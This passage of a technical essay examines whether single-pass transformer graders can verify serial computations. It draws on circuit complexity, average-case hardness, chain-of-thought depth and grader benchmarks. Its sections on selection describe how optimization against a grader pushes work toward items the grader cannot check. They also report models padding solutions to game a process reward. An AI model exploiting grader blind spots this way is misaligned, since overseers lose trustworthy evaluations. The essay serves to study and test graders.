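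Adding layers would also be an easy remedy if depth did become the constraint. At the rate Merrill and Sabharwal measured, a model needs about five more layers to follow a list of rotations twice as long. Engineers could therefore keep up with a yearly doubling for a long time, though a model trained without dense supervision and a careful curriculum might not use the added layers.

People who see the limits as a warning can reply that the horizon is an average over tasks, many of which are not serial. Better training can keep improving a model on those tasks without adding layers. On a strictly serial task, better training must stop helping once the model uses all its depth well, and an average would not show that the model had reached that point.

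The trend also matters for graders for a reason unrelated to circuit theory. Ward and colleagues compare their figure with a doubling time of 182 days for software tasks on which models may reason in writing. The two figures come from different sets of tasks, but if both trends continue, the length of work that reasoning models can produce will double about twice as often as the length a model can do in one pass, and the ratio between the two will double roughly once a year. A single-pass grader would then depend more and more on how much of the serial work the author writes down, even if its own ability kept improving.

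## Whether the hard cases are typical, and what selection does to them

A single-pass grader's weakness at serial computation does little harm if submissions rarely expose it. The frequency depends on where the submissions come from, and it can change once people or training procedures choose submissions by the grader's verdicts.

### Worst case, average case and heuristics

A problem is hard in the worst case if every algorithm of a given kind fails on at least one input. *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* (Impagliazzo, 1995) points out that this reveals little about practice. Two problems can be equally hard in the worst case even though an algorithm quickly solves most real instances of one and few of the other. To make a claim about typical inputs, a theorist has to specify a probability distribution over the inputs. *Average-Case Complexity* (Bogdanov and Trevisan, 2008) calls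 a problem paired with such a distribution a distributional problem. It is hard on average if every algorithm of the given kind fails on a noticeable fraction of inputs drawn from the distribution.

An algorithm that succeeds on most inputs is a heuristic. Bogdanov and Trevisan call a heuristic errorless if it either gives the correct answer or reports that it has none. Other heuristics always answer and are sometimes wrong. If an errorless heuristic abstains on 10% of yes-or-no questions, replacing its abstentions with coin flips produces a heuristic with a 5% error rate. Turning a heuristic that makes errors into an errorless one is harder, and Impagliazzo left open whether the two standards are equivalent for problems in NP. A grader that must always accept or reject cannot abstain, so its failures are wrong verdicts.

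He and colleagues adapt these ideas to transformers by defining three degrees of seriality:

- A task is inherently serial if no shallow circuit family gets every input right.
- It is average-case serial if there is a fixed fraction of inputs, such as 1%, that every shallow family gets wrong once the inputs are long enough. Different families may fail on different inputs.
- It is maximally serial if no shallow family beats guessing by more than a negligible amount on long inputs.

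Only the first definition ignores the distribution of inputs, so the same group can give tasks of different degrees. The table shows this for long lists, assuming the conjecture.

| Lists to multiply | Degree | Best shallow accuracy at finding the answer | Verdict accuracy a shallow grader can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| A5, almost always with at most three rotations that move the solid | inherently serial | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
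| S5, random | average-case serial | 1 in 60 (guessing: 1 in 120) | about 75% |
| A5, random | maximally serial | 1 in 60 (guessing: 1 in 60) | about 50% |

The last column is a new calculation, which assumes that half of the claims are right and that the wrong ones are random.

In the first row, nearly every entry in a list leaves the solid where it is. A shallow circuit can use counting to find the few entries that move it, then look up their product. The circuit still fails on some lists, which makes the task inherently serial, but those lists almost never occur. The construction works for any fixed number of entries that move the solid.

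S5 is the group of all 120 rearrangements of five objects. Half of them are even, meaning that an even number of swaps produces them, and these form the group A5. A shallow circuit can tell whether the product of a list is even or odd by counting the odd entries, which narrows the candidates from 120 to 60. A grader that uses this check accepts every correct answer and rejects the 60 of 119 wrong answers that have the wrong parity. Random lists from A5 allow no such partial check.

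### Satisfiability, where solvers beat the worst case

The most encouraging precedent for sceptics is satisfiability (SAT), the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a formula's variables makes the formula true. SAT is NP-complete, so a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for everything in NP. For a standard version with n variables, the best algorithm with a proven guarantee takes up to roughly 1.31^n steps, or about 10^117 steps for 1,000 variables. Yet SAT solvers handle formulas with millions of variables from hardware and software verification, as Li, Chung and colleagues note in *On the Hierarchical Community Structure of Practical Boolean Formulas*.

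Researchers can only partly explain why solvers are fast on industrial formulas. Ansótegui, Bonet and colleagues (2016), in *Community Structure in Industrial SAT Instances*, examine the idea that the variables of an industrial formula form clusters, with many constraints inside each cluster and few between them. Solver developers found most of their techniques by experiment, and many researchers believe that these techniques exploit such structure. Another possible explanation is low treewidth, which means that the network of constraints closely resembles a tree. Low treewidth provably makes a formula easy, but it does not seem to account for how solvers behave in practice. Clustering matches practice better, but no theorem uses it to explain the solvers' speed.

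For graders, the argument is that real submissions also have structure, which training can exploit even if nobody can define it. This is reasonable, because a grader's developers, like solver developers, need to know only that a method works on the inputs they meet. But the success of SAT solvers on industrial formulas does not extend to formulas in general. According to Bogdanov and Trevisan, researchers believe that random formulas with certain numbers of clauses are hard, though this is unproven. Similarly, a grader's good record on ordinary work does not guarantee that it will be reliable on a different mix of submissions.

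The analogy is weaker on how failures are detected. Anyone can check a satisfying assignment that a solver finds, and many solvers also write a checkable proof when no assignment exists. When a solver cannot finish, its user sees that it has run out of time. Solvers therefore behave much like errorless heuristics, and their developers could see which formulas still needed work. A grader's wrong verdict, however, looks exactly like a right one. Detecting it requires the correct verdict from another source, which may take a lot of work to obtain for long serial items.

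### Why hard lists of rotations cannot be rare

Hard inputs are typical for the A5 word problem. A technique called a random self-reduction turns any list of rotations into a random list whose answer reveals the original answer. *Shielding circuits with groups* (Miles and Viola, 2014) traces the technique to work by Kilian in 1988 and uses it in cryptography to protect a circuit's secrets from an attacker who can observe all its wires but can compute only simple functions of what they carry.

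Take a list of three rotations, g1, g2 and g3. Choose four random rotations, h0 to h3, and replace each g_i with h_(i−1)⁻¹ g_i h_i, where ⁻¹ marks the reverse rotation. The product of the new list is

(h0⁻¹ g1 h1)(h1⁻¹ g2 h2)(h2⁻¹ g3 h3) = h0⁻¹ (g1 g2 g3) h3.

Each h in the middle is next to its inverse, so the two cancel. Multiplying the result by h0 on the left and h3⁻¹ on the right recovers the original product. The same cancellation works for a list of any length.

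The new list is completely random, whatever the original was. If h0 is fixed, every choice of h1, h2 and h3 gives a different list. There are 60³ choices and 60³ possible lists, so each list is equally likely.

Suppose a circuit gives the right product for 90% of random lists of some length. Even if it always fails on one particular list, a user can disguise that list, run the circuit and undo the disguise, and the answer will be right with probability 90%. With 23 independent disguises, the majority answer is wrong less than once in a million. Disguising takes one small lookup per rotation, the 23 copies run side by side, and a majority vote is a form of counting, so the combined circuit is only slightly deeper than the original. Therefore, if no shallow circuit gives the right product for every list, none does so for 90% of random lists.

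This step works separately at each input length, so it holds even for inputs of 20 or 50 rotations. It leaves open whether a shallow circuit of a given size succeeds at those lengths.

A majority vote is not enough when the circuit barely beats guessing, because the circuit may favor a particular wrong answer. He and colleagues solve this by recording how often the circuit's answer is off by each of the 60 rotations. Because of the random h0, this error pattern is the same for every original list, so the new circuit needs to store only 60 numbers. It runs many disguised copies and picks the answer that best fits the stored pattern.

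Two answers could both fit only if shifting the pattern by some rotation left it almost unchanged. In A5, this would force the whole pattern to be almost flat, because any rotation that moves the solid, together with the rotations by the same angle about equivalent axes, generates the entire group. A flat pattern means an accuracy of 1 in 60, which contradicts the assumption that the circuit beats guessing. The argument fails in S5 because even rearrangements combine only into even ones, and the parity check takes advantage of that.

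The number of copies grows with n and with the inverse square of the advantage over guessing. For 1,000 rotations and an accuracy one percentage point above guessing, the formula in the proof allows about 3 × 10^14 copies. That is acceptable in a theorem about polynomial size, but it means that a real model could beat guessing by one percentage point at this length without yielding a practical circuit for every list.

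The claim that random lists defeat shallow circuits still depends on the non-uniform version of the conjecture that NC1 is not contained in TC0. Miles and Viola use this conjecture to prove hardness at infinitely many list lengths. The bound from He and colleagues covers all sufficiently long lists, so it requires the slightly stronger assumption that every shallow family fails at every large enough length. For transformers of constant precision, no conjecture is needed. Miles and Viola prove that AC0 circuits have at most a tiny advantage in distinguishing random lists with one product from random lists with another, and they also cover circuits with a small number of majority gates.

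Satisfiability (SAT) almost certainly has no random self-reduction of this kind. *A Note on the Hardness of Problems from Cryptographic Group Actions* (2022) restates the known result that if an NP-hard problem had one that prepared all its random inputs in advance, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its third level. The hierarchy is a series of complexity classes that extends NP, and theorists believe that all its levels are different. SAT can therefore be hard in the worst case but easy on most of the formulas people encounter in practice. The A5 word problem can't be hard in the worst case and easy on random lists, so SAT, the sceptics' best precedent, doesn't apply to it.

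Most serial tasks are not known to share this property. The disguise requires steps that can be reversed with little computation, and some steps, such as rounding monthly interest to the nearest cent, lose information and can't be reversed at all. Even reversible steps may not be enough. *Interactive shallow Clifford circuits* (2019) considers multiplying a list of matrices of 0s and 1s, where the matrices get larger as the list gets longer. Disguising such a list requires random matrices and their inverses, and inverting a matrix is as hard as the original problem.

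For some groups, however, the result extends to deeper circuits. *Iterated group products and leakage resilience against NC^1* (2013) shows that if the group grows with the list, even NC1 circuits, which have logarithmic depth and two-input gates, fail on random products. This relies on a different conjecture, that NC1 is smaller than the class of problems solvable with logarithmic memory. The result does not show that a transformer would fail if its number of layers grows in proportion to log n, because each layer can combine many inputs at once, unlike a two-input gate.

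### From solvers to graders

These results limit graders because, as shown earlier, a grader of bare answers can be used as a weak solver. A grader that accepts 90% of correct claims about random lists and 10% of random wrong ones can be used to build a guesser that is right 3.0% of the time, compared with 1.7% for blind guessing. The self-reduction would turn even this small gain into a perfect solver for every list. Under the conjecture, therefore, no shallow grader can stay this accurate as lists get longer.

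The disguise also works directly on the grader, with far fewer copies. When a user disguises the list, the claimed orientation v becomes h0⁻¹ v hn. This doesn't change whether a claim is right. If the claim is wrong, the rotation separating it from the truth keeps its angle, but its axis becomes random among the equivalent ones. The smallest set of errors with the same angle contains 12 of the 59 possible errors. A grader that accepts 10% of wrong claims overall can therefore accept at most 49% of wrong claims with any particular error angle, since 0.1 × 59/12 is about 0.49.

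Suppose a user runs this grader on 200 disguised versions of a claim and accepts the claim if more than 70% of the verdicts are favorable. Right claims receive favorable verdicts 90% of the time on average, and wrong ones at most 49%, so the final verdict is wrong less than once in a million, for any list of that length. A grader that is fairly good on random lists can thus be turned into one that is nearly perfect on all lists, with 200 times the size and little extra depth. For short lists, this is a way to improve a fairly good grader. At lengths where a perfect grader of that larger size and depth is impossible, the fairly good one is impossible too.

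### How many real submissions resemble random lists

The self-reduction shows that random lists are as hard as any others, but it does not show that structured lists are hard. The submissions a grader actually receives may be much easier than random ones.

One reason is that most entries in a real record may have no effect on the result. In a list of 1,000 rotations where each has a 1% chance of moving the solid, about ten move it, and four rounds of pairing can combine them. The list still becomes serial as it grows, but a hundred times more slowly.

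Wrong answers in real work are also rarely random. Many have the wrong sign, the wrong last digit or an implausible size, and a shallow grader can check for all of these without redoing the calculation. The parity check for S5 catches half of all random errors. If a task allowed five independent checks that each caught half, about 3% of wrong answers would pass them all. He and colleagues show that the accuracy ceiling on a group's word problem falls to the level of guessing only if the group offers no such shortcut, and A5 is an unusually pure example of a group without one.

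On the other hand, hard cases also occur outside puzzles about rotations. *Parallels Between Phase Transitions and Circuit Complexity?* (2019) studies a statistical inference problem in which labels pass from parent to child down a branching tree, with random changes along the way. The task is to infer the root's label from the labels at the leaves. For one version, the paper shows that any algorithm that solves the problem could also beat guessing on the A5 word problem, so a shallow circuit presumably cannot solve that version. That version was designed to contain the word problem, so the result is evidence that inference from noisy data can be serial on average, but only weak evidence that common inference tasks are serial on average.

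Math benchmarks give a rough idea of how much models currently rely on written steps. A study by He and colleagues replaced the chains of thought of four open-weight models with filler on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems. Accuracy fell by 52 to 60 percentage points, but the models still solved between 13% and 33% of the problems. The largest model kept the most accuracy. The drop doesn't measure the share of problems that need serial steps, because the Qwen3 models in the same study also failed without reasoning on groups that counting can handle. Grading also differs from solving because a grader sees the solution's written steps.

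Theory cannot supply the missing figure. Bogdanov and Trevisan acknowledge that average-case complexity has little to offer when both the problem and the distribution are natural. Impagliazzo adds that the distributions found in practice are often difficult to describe. In his 1995 essay, he writes that training a neural network to imitate human experts implicitly assumes that a constant-depth threshold circuit can do the task, which is "not always reasonable". The operator of a particular grader has to measure whether this assumption holds for most of its workload.

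### A small share of serial items

Even a small share can dominate a grader's errors. Suppose that 95% of submissions are ordinary and the grader misjudges 2% of them, while 5% are serial and it misjudges half. The overall error rate is

0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 50% = 1.9% + 2.5% = 4.4%.

More than half of the errors come from 5% of submissions. An operator who saw only the overall accuracy of 95.6% would have no reason to suspect that the grader was guessing on an entire category. The next table keeps the two error rates fixed and changes only the share of submissions in that category.

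| Serial share of submissions | Overall error | Share of errors from serial items |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.4% | 57% |
| 10% | 6.8% | 74% |
| 20% | 11.6% | 86% |
| 40% | 21.2% | 94% |

The grader is the same in every row, so a test on the first mix would be accurate for that mix but badly misleading for the last. These figures are hypothetical, and 50% is the extreme case for serial items, since partial checks can lower it.

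### How selection changes the mix

The share of serial solutions can rise without anyone intending it. Graders are often used for best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N solutions to a problem and the grader chooses among them. Suppose the system picks at random from the solutions the grader accepts. If the error rates are the same as before, and ordinary and serial solutions are equally likely to be right, the makeup of the accepted pool depends on how often the model solves the problem correctly.

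| Solutions that are right | Solutions accepted | Serial share of accepted solutions | Accepted solutions that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 5% | 4.4% |
| 10% | 13.5% | 18% | 29% |
| 2% | 6.2% | 40% | 69% |

When half of the solutions are right, selection leaves the share of serial solutions at 5%. On problems that the author almost always gets wrong, the grader rejects nearly all the ordinary solutions but passes half of the serial ones, so one round of selection raises their share from 5% to 40%.

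Serial items account for only some of the wrong solutions accepted in the last row. When just 2% of solutions are right, a grader with a 2% error rate accepts about as many wrong solutions as right ones, so half of the accepted solutions would be wrong even if none were serial. The serial items raise this share to 69%.

Training that rewards acceptance can shift what the author writes. In this example, the grader accepts ordinary solutions at a rate of 2% plus 96% of the author's success rate, and it accepts serial ones half the time, whatever that rate is. The two acceptance rates are equal when the author solves half of the problems. Above that point, training favors ordinary work, which the grader can check, but below it, training favors serial work that the grader cannot judge. If training on hard problems raised the serial share of new submissions to 40%, the grader's overall error would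 be the 21.2% in the earlier table.

Impagliazzo describes the same problem in circuit design. An engineer who wants the smallest circuit for some function might first build a checker that recognizes correct circuits, then search for the smallest one it accepts. A checker that works on most circuits may not help, because the engineer is searching for unusually small ones, and those may be the ones on which the checker fails. Testing the checker on typical circuits would not reveal these failures.

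His essay also covers the effort needed to find hard cases. In Heuristica, one of his hypothetical worlds, NP problems are hard in the worst case but easy on average for every distribution that an efficient program can generate. Hard inputs exist there but are hard to find, and the time needed to solve a problem grows with the time someone spent thinking it up. Suppose solving always takes twice as long as thinking up the problem, and each solution leads to the next problem. The accumulated effort then triples every time, and after ten rounds it has grown by a factor of 59,049. Training against a grader accumulates search in a similar way, because each round starts from the results of the last, but the depth of a single-pass grader stays fixed.

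Finding a hard list of rotations takes no search, because a random list is as hard as any other. An author can easily produce one along with its correct answer by choosing a random sequence of orientations and writing down the rotation between each neighboring pair. Each rotation takes one lookup, and all the lookups can run in parallel, so even a single-pass author could produce correct bare answers that no single-pass grader could confirm for long lists.

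Bogdanov and Trevisan present a theorem showing that, under one distribution, an algorithm that does well enough on average also does well in the worst case. The distribution makes an input more likely the shorter its shortest description is. If an algorithm makes mistakes on inputs of length n, the first of those inputs has a very short description, "the first input of length n on which this algorithm is wrong", so it is fairly likely. An algorithm whose average error is below 1/n³ therefore cannot be wrong on any long input. Nobody can efficiently draw samples from this distribution, and real selection is much weaker, but it too gives extra weight to inputs because the grader fails on them.

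### Serial errors and superficial ones

Selection favors any error that gets work accepted, whatever its cause. If a grader accepts wrong solutions to serial problems half the time and accepts work with some superficial flaw 90% of the time, optimization will favor the superficial flaw once it turns up. A grader's limit on serial computation is therefore likely to matter most after its developers have removed the weaknesses that are easier to exploit.

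In the ScalePRM experiment, models padded their solutions with needless sub-steps to raise their score. This worked because the reward averaged the scores of the steps. Each added step was easy to check, so a deeper grader would have scored it about the same. The experiment is evidence that optimization finds weaknesses in a reward, but it did not vary the amount of serial work hidden between steps, so it cannot show whether optimization also finds gaps that hide a lot of that work.

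Developers can often correct a superficial weakness by collecting examples of it and training the grader further. If the errors come from the grader's limited depth, more examples cannot correct them on inputs long enough for the limit to apply, although they may teach the grader to recognize such inputs. Developers could tell the two kinds of error apart by comparing the grader's mistakes before and after optimization. A growing share of superficial flaws would show up at every length of hidden work, while errors from limited depth should increase with that length.

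Recognizing a serial item is often much easier than judging it. For a list of rotations, the grader only has to count the rotations between one written orientation and the next, which is a shallow computation. A grader that abstained whenever the gap was too long would behave more like an errorless heuristic. In the example with 5% serial items, it would give no verdict on those and misjudge 2% of the rest. Selection could no longer favor serial items, since the grader would never accept one. The operator could ask the author for the missing steps, or pass the item to a grader that works through them in writing.

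## Graders that reason at length before judging

The TC0 limit does not cover a grader that writes out its reasoning before the verdict, because each token it writes adds another pass through its layers.

### How written tokens add depth

In Merrill and Sabharwal's translation into gates, one pass of a transformer with L layers becomes a circuit of depth 3 + (9 + 2s)L. A grader that writes T tokens before its verdict makes T + 1 passes, and each pass needs the token from the one before. Stacking the circuits gives a depth of

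(T + 1) × (3 + (9 + 2s)L).

If T grows with the length of the submission, the circuit's depth grows too, and the proof no longer shows that the grader is in TC0. To check a list of rotations, the grader can write down the orientation after each one. Each pass then only has to find the last written orientation and the next rotation, and look up the orientation that results.

Li and colleagues proved more generally that a constant-depth transformer with T written steps can solve any problem that a circuit with T gates can solve. The transformer evaluates the gates one at a time, looking up the values already written for each gate's inputs and writing its output. The number of steps needed therefore depends on the circuit's size, not its depth. The result holds even at constant precision, where a single pass cannot compute parity on long inputs.

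Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, studied how the problems a transformer can solve depend on the number of reasoning steps it takes before answering. For an input of length n, a number of steps proportional to log n adds little to what one pass can do. A number proportional to n adds more, including the ability to follow a list of rotations. With a polynomial number of steps, transformers can solve exactly the problems in the class P, as *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarises the result. They cannot solve problems outside P because an ordinary computer can simulate them in polynomial time. A reasoning grader with polynomially many tokens therefore cannot confirm that a travelling salesman's route is the shortest, unless P equals NP.

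These theorems prove that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them.

### How long the chain has to be

Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) proved in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* that the chain of thought must grow at least in proportion to the input's length for four tasks: parity, multiplication, finding a median, and deciding whether a path connects two points in a network. The proof does not rely on a conjecture, but it covers only hard attention, an idealisation in which each attention head reads only the position with the highest score.

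The proof first fixes a small share of the input to draw the attention heads towards the fixed positions. Each value inside the model then depends on at most c of the remaining positions, where c does not grow with the length of the input. If the chain of thought is much shorter than the input, fixing the few positions that its tokens depend on determines the whole chain and the answer, while most of the input is still free to change. This contradicts the assumption that the model computes parity, because changing any bit changes the parity.

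Amiri and colleagues also proved that, for tasks that track a fixed number of states, a hard-attention transformer either needs no chain of thought or needs one that grows in proportion to the length of the input. Tracking the rotations of a dodecahedron requires a chain that grows this way.

The bound does not apply directly to real graders, because real attention spreads its weight over many positions and, with suitable parameters, can compute parity in one pass. Experimental results are still consistent with the bound. Transformers that Amiri and colleagues trained on parity, with up to 500 bits, succeeded when they output at least about every third running result. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o1-mini, also produced chains of thought that grew at least in proportion to the input.

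### Filler tokens and erased chains

A filler token has content fixed in advance, such as a dot. Filler tokens give the model more positions to compute in, but the model processes them all in the same pass, so they add width, not depth. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, proved that idealised transformers with a polynomial amount of filler can compute everything in TC0 and nothing more. In their construction, each filler token handles one combination of input positions, and the model evaluates all the combinations in parallel. The forum post *Filler tokens don’t allow sequential reasoning* describes a model with six attention heads that learned to search up to 364 triples of numbers for one that summed to zero, by spreading the triples over a row of dots.

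A result from December 2025 seems to contradict this. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, reported in a forum post that filler raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 45% to 51% on mathematics problems that it had to answer without reasoning. A reply to the post suggests how the two findings could be compatible. Suppose a problem takes 20 dependent steps and the model needs five layers for each, or 100 in total. If the model can spread the work of each step over filler positions and finish it in four layers, it needs only 80. The problem still has 20 dependent steps, but it can now fit within the model's existing depth. Filler stops helping in this way once each step uses as few layers as possible.

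Filler placed after a question may also help because each token in a decoder can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so only tokens at the end can attend to the whole question. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that if the number of filler tokens equals the input length times the number of layers, a decoder can do whatever a transformer of the same depth can do when every token attends to every other. This again adds no depth. On either explanation, Greenblatt's result is a sign that the model had not been making full use of its layers.

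Removing a real chain of reasoning has a much larger effect than adding filler. In tests by He and colleagues, removing it lowered MATH-500 scores by 52 to 60 percentage points, and the loss was roughly the same for small and large models. Qwen3-32B lost even more on AIME problems, 82 points on the 2024 contest and 69 on the 2025 one.

Scrambling the order of a chain's tokens was as harmful as erasing the chain. Accuracy fell to zero on AIME and to 33% on MATH-500, although the correct answer still appeared somewhere in 33% to 45% of the scrambled chains. The pattern also held for 19 checkpoints of Qwen3 models trained further with reinforcement learning, whether the reward was correct or random.

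These are all solving tasks, and the losses could be very different in grading. A grader whose chain is erased can still read the steps in the submission, so it may lose almost nothing if those steps are complete. If the submission is a bare answer, the grader has to do the solver's work, and the loss could be about as large as in solving. The figures also don't show how much of the work was serial, since nobody knows the ceilings of MATH-500 or AIME.

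### The same model with and without reasoning

Evidence on graders comes from studies that switch a model's reasoning on and off. *Generative Verifiers* (2024), a forerunner of these studies, trained models to write out a check before giving a yes-or-no verdict. More recent studies use hybrid models such as Qwen3, which can answer with or without reasoning using the same weights.

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested three small Qwen3 models on RewardBench, where the grader reads two responses to a prompt and picks the better one. Each model saw every pair in both orders. The table gives the results for the 4-billion-parameter model. The last column is a new calculation from the paper's figures.

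| Type of item | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 95.1% | 96.1% | 20% |
| Difficult chat | 60.1% | 78.8% | 47% |
| Safety | 84.2% | 87.7% | 22% |
| Mathematics and code | 77.1% | 96.1% | 83% |

Jayarao and colleagues write that the gap between the two modes is consistently largest on difficult chat, but their table shows larger gains in percentage points for mathematics and code at all three model sizes. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, stayed below 50% on difficult chat and safety even with reasoning, so writing more does not help a model that lacks the basic ability.

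The same study also tested other ways to improve the non-reasoning mode. On mathematics and code, combining three verdicts raised accuracy only from 77.1% to 77.8% and took three times the computation, while reasoning reached 96.1% with about two and a half times. A small gain from voting would be expected if the verdicts share a weakness, whether a lack of depth or something else. Giving the grader a reference answer written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised accuracy to 85.7%, presumably because the grader had less to work out. On safety, accuracy was 95.3% with a detailed rubric and 87.7% with reasoning.

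Many of the errors made without reasoning looked like guesses. When the two responses swapped places, the 4-billion-parameter model gave the same verdict on mathematics and code only 76% of the time without reasoning, compared with 96% with reasoning.

*Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison on RewardBench, its successor RewardBench 2, and a harder set of paired responses called JudgeBench. Reasoning raised overall accuracy from 70.0% to 78.4% for the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3, from 82.0% to 86.5% for the 4-billion one, and from 82.2% to 87.9% for the 8-billion one. With reasoning, the smallest model used 19 times as many tokens and the others about six times as many. The gains were mostly in mathematics and coding. Accuracy on safety and knowledge questions improved little, and some results got worse.

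The non-reasoning graders in this study were instructed to write a short explanation before the verdict, so they were not single-pass graders. The study therefore compares short reasoning with long reasoning, and the gap between long reasoning and a true single-pass grader may be wider. A grader that gives its score first and its reasons second is a single-pass grader however much it writes, because an explanation written after the verdict cannot have helped to compute it.

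Reasoning also turned some correct verdicts into wrong ones. In one JudgeBench example, about testing a patient's sense of vibration with a tuning fork, the 'non-reasoning' grader picked the better response and the reasoning grader did not. Zhang and colleagues attribute such cases to irrelevant considerations introduced by the reasoning. They trained a small network to decide, for each item, whether the grader should reason. For a pair of 8-billion-parameter Llama models, always reasoning gave 79.9% accuracy, while using the network gave 80.9% with about 70% of the compute. The Qwen3 models could not make this decision themselves, because they answered yes more than 99% of the time when asked whether an item needed step-by-step reasoning.

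*CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 graders on 5,352 pairs of responses to programming-contest problems. Only one response in each pair was correct, and the graders had to identify it without running any code. Models trained to reason at length did best. One of them, Qwen3-8B, outperformed models of up to 70 billion parameters trained specially for judging. These results are weaker evidence about reasoning than the Qwen3 comparisons, because the models also differ in age, training data and design, and many of the lower-scoring graders wrote a rationale too.

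In *Heimdall*, Shi and Jin (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a model to judge whether the final answer of a mathematics solution was correct. The grader saw only the solver's final summary, not its chain of thought. During training, the grader's accuracy on solutions to the 2024 AIME rose from 62.5% to 94.5% while its responses grew longer. The starting model already reasoned before judging, so the study does not compare long reasoning with single-pass grading. It also does not isolate the effect of length, because accuracy rose fastest early in training, when response length was fluctuating rather than steadily growing.

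### Whether the gain follows serial depth

If reasoning helps graders because it adds depth, the gain should be largest where checking takes the most serial work. None of these studies tests that, because they sort items by subject, which is a poor proxy for depth. Mathematics includes long multiplications, which need little depth, and a chat response may contain a schedule that a grader has to check date by date.

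In at least one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, reasoning helped because the grader checked the answer, not because it added depth. The question was how many times 7 divides the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 50. The answer is eight, because there are seven multiples of 7 and 49 counts twice. The non-reasoning grader preferred the response that undercounted, because its explanation was more detailed. The reasoning grader chose correctly after doing two divisions and an addition, which a shallow circuit can easily do.

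Another explanation is that developers train models to reason mainly on mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer, so we would expect reasoning to work best on those subjects. A hybrid model with its reasoning switched off may also do worse than a model trained to answer immediately, which would exaggerate the gain from reasoning on every subject.

Jiang and colleagues' data contain a hint that depth matters. In one of their three tasks, the grader sees two test cases for a program, each with an input and the program's supposed output, and must pick the correct one. This resembles grading a bare answer, because nothing shows how the output was produced. Jiang and colleagues rated each item's difficulty by how many strong models judged it correctly. They rated 59% of the test-case pairs as hard, compared with 39% for finished programs and 40% for repaired ones. But the items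 also differ in other ways, and the ratings do not compare graders with and without reasoning.

A worked example in *Heimdall* shows why a problem that looks serial may not need a serial check. The problem concerns term 2025 of a sequence in which a rule gives each term from the one before. Applying the rule directly takes 2,024 steps. The solution instead derives a general formula, and the grader checks the derivation and tests the formula against the known conditions. Contest problems usually have such a shortcut because people have to solve them by hand. A large gain on contest problems is therefore weak evidence of a gain on work that has no shortcut, such as composing a long list of rotations or tracing a program's execution.

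### Slips, budgets and chains that do no work

Once depth no longer limits a grader, the length of the list it can handle depends on how reliably it performs each step. If it applies each rotation correctly with probability 0.999, and errors are independent, it has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 rotations without an error. If the probability is 0.9999, that chance rises to 90%, and it falls to 37% only at 10,000 rotations. Cutting the error rate per step to a tenth therefore lets the grader handle a list about ten times as long with the same chance of making no errors.

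For rotations, slips mostly make the grader reject correct answers. After a single slip, the orientation it computes is always wrong, because the later rotations carry the error forward. The grader then rejects a correct answer, and it accepts an incorrect one only if the slip happens to produce the same wrong orientation, about one time in 59. With 0.999 accuracy per step, a grader that computes 1,000 rotations would therefore reject about 63% of correct answers but accept only about 1% of incorrect ones.

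Taking a majority vote over such verdicts makes a correct answer even more likely to be rejected, because most runs reject it. Taking the most common computed orientation works better. The right orientation comes up in 37% of the runs, and the errors scatter over the other 59 orientations, so with 25 independent runs the most common one is right more than 99% of the time.

In practice, a grader's errors are correlated across repeated judgments of the same solution. When Shi and Jin combined repeated judgments of each solution by majority vote, accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 94.5% to about 97.5% and then stopped improving. They attribute the remaining failures to a bias in the model that more computation does not remove. A problem's difficulty did not reliably predict these failures. On one problem that the solver got right 67% of the time, the grader misjudged 17 of 64 solutions.

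Longer reasoning also gives a grader more chances to report faults that don't exist. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a verifier for mathematical proofs whose training included a further check on its criticisms, which substantially reduced the number of nonexistent faults it reported.

A token budget can cut a chain of reasoning short. In *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026), graders that are allowed to reason get 256 tokens before they have to answer. If writing down the result of one rotation takes eight tokens, the budget covers 32 rotations, and the final pass has to handle any others. Any fixed budget limits the number of passes, so the grader is formally a shallow circuit again, though in practice the circuit may be very deep. With 2,048 tokens, Qwen3-32B makes 2,049 passes through 64 layers, or more than 131,000 layers in a row, yet it still mostly fails at 12 rotations.

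*Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) tested ordinary reasoning models on ProcessBench, a set of mathematics solutions labelled with the first wrong step, and could not extract an overall verdict from a substantial number of the reasoning chains. Rewording a small part of the instructions also changed the score by up to 3 or 4 points. An operator has to decide whether a missing verdict counts as a pass or a fail. If it counts as a pass, the submissions that take longest to check get through unchecked. If it counts as a fail, the grader penalises long work even when it is correct.

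A chain can also be long without doing any serial work. A grader may restate the submission, call each step reasonable and accept the conclusion without recomputing anything. The Depth theorem of He and colleagues shows that if a shallow circuit could have written the grader's whole chain on all but a fraction λ of the inputs, the grader's accuracy is at most the task's ceiling plus λ. For example, suppose a grader must check the orientations claimed for long random lists of rotations, and half the claims are correct. The ceiling for verdicts on this task is about 50%, so a grader that only paraphrases the submission on 90% of the lists can be right at most about 60% of the time, however many tokens it writes.

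Reasoning reduces graders' bias toward longer responses but does not eliminate it. Jayarao and colleagues had another model pad the worse response in each pair, then measured how often the 4-billion-parameter grader kept its verdict. It kept its verdict 74% of the time without reasoning and 83% with it. On mathematics and code, the figures were 88% and 95%.

A grader that can run code can leave the serial work to an ordinary computer, which can apply a million rotations in order without error. The model only has to write the right program and read the result. Jiang and colleagues obtained their correct verdicts this way, by running the candidate programs on unit tests.

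## Testing a grader for a serial limit

An operator can test whether a particular grader lacks the depth for some kind of work by varying the number of dependent steps in the submissions and keeping everything else the same. An overall accuracy score is not enough, because submissions with more serial work are usually also longer and have more places to go wrong.

### Building the test items

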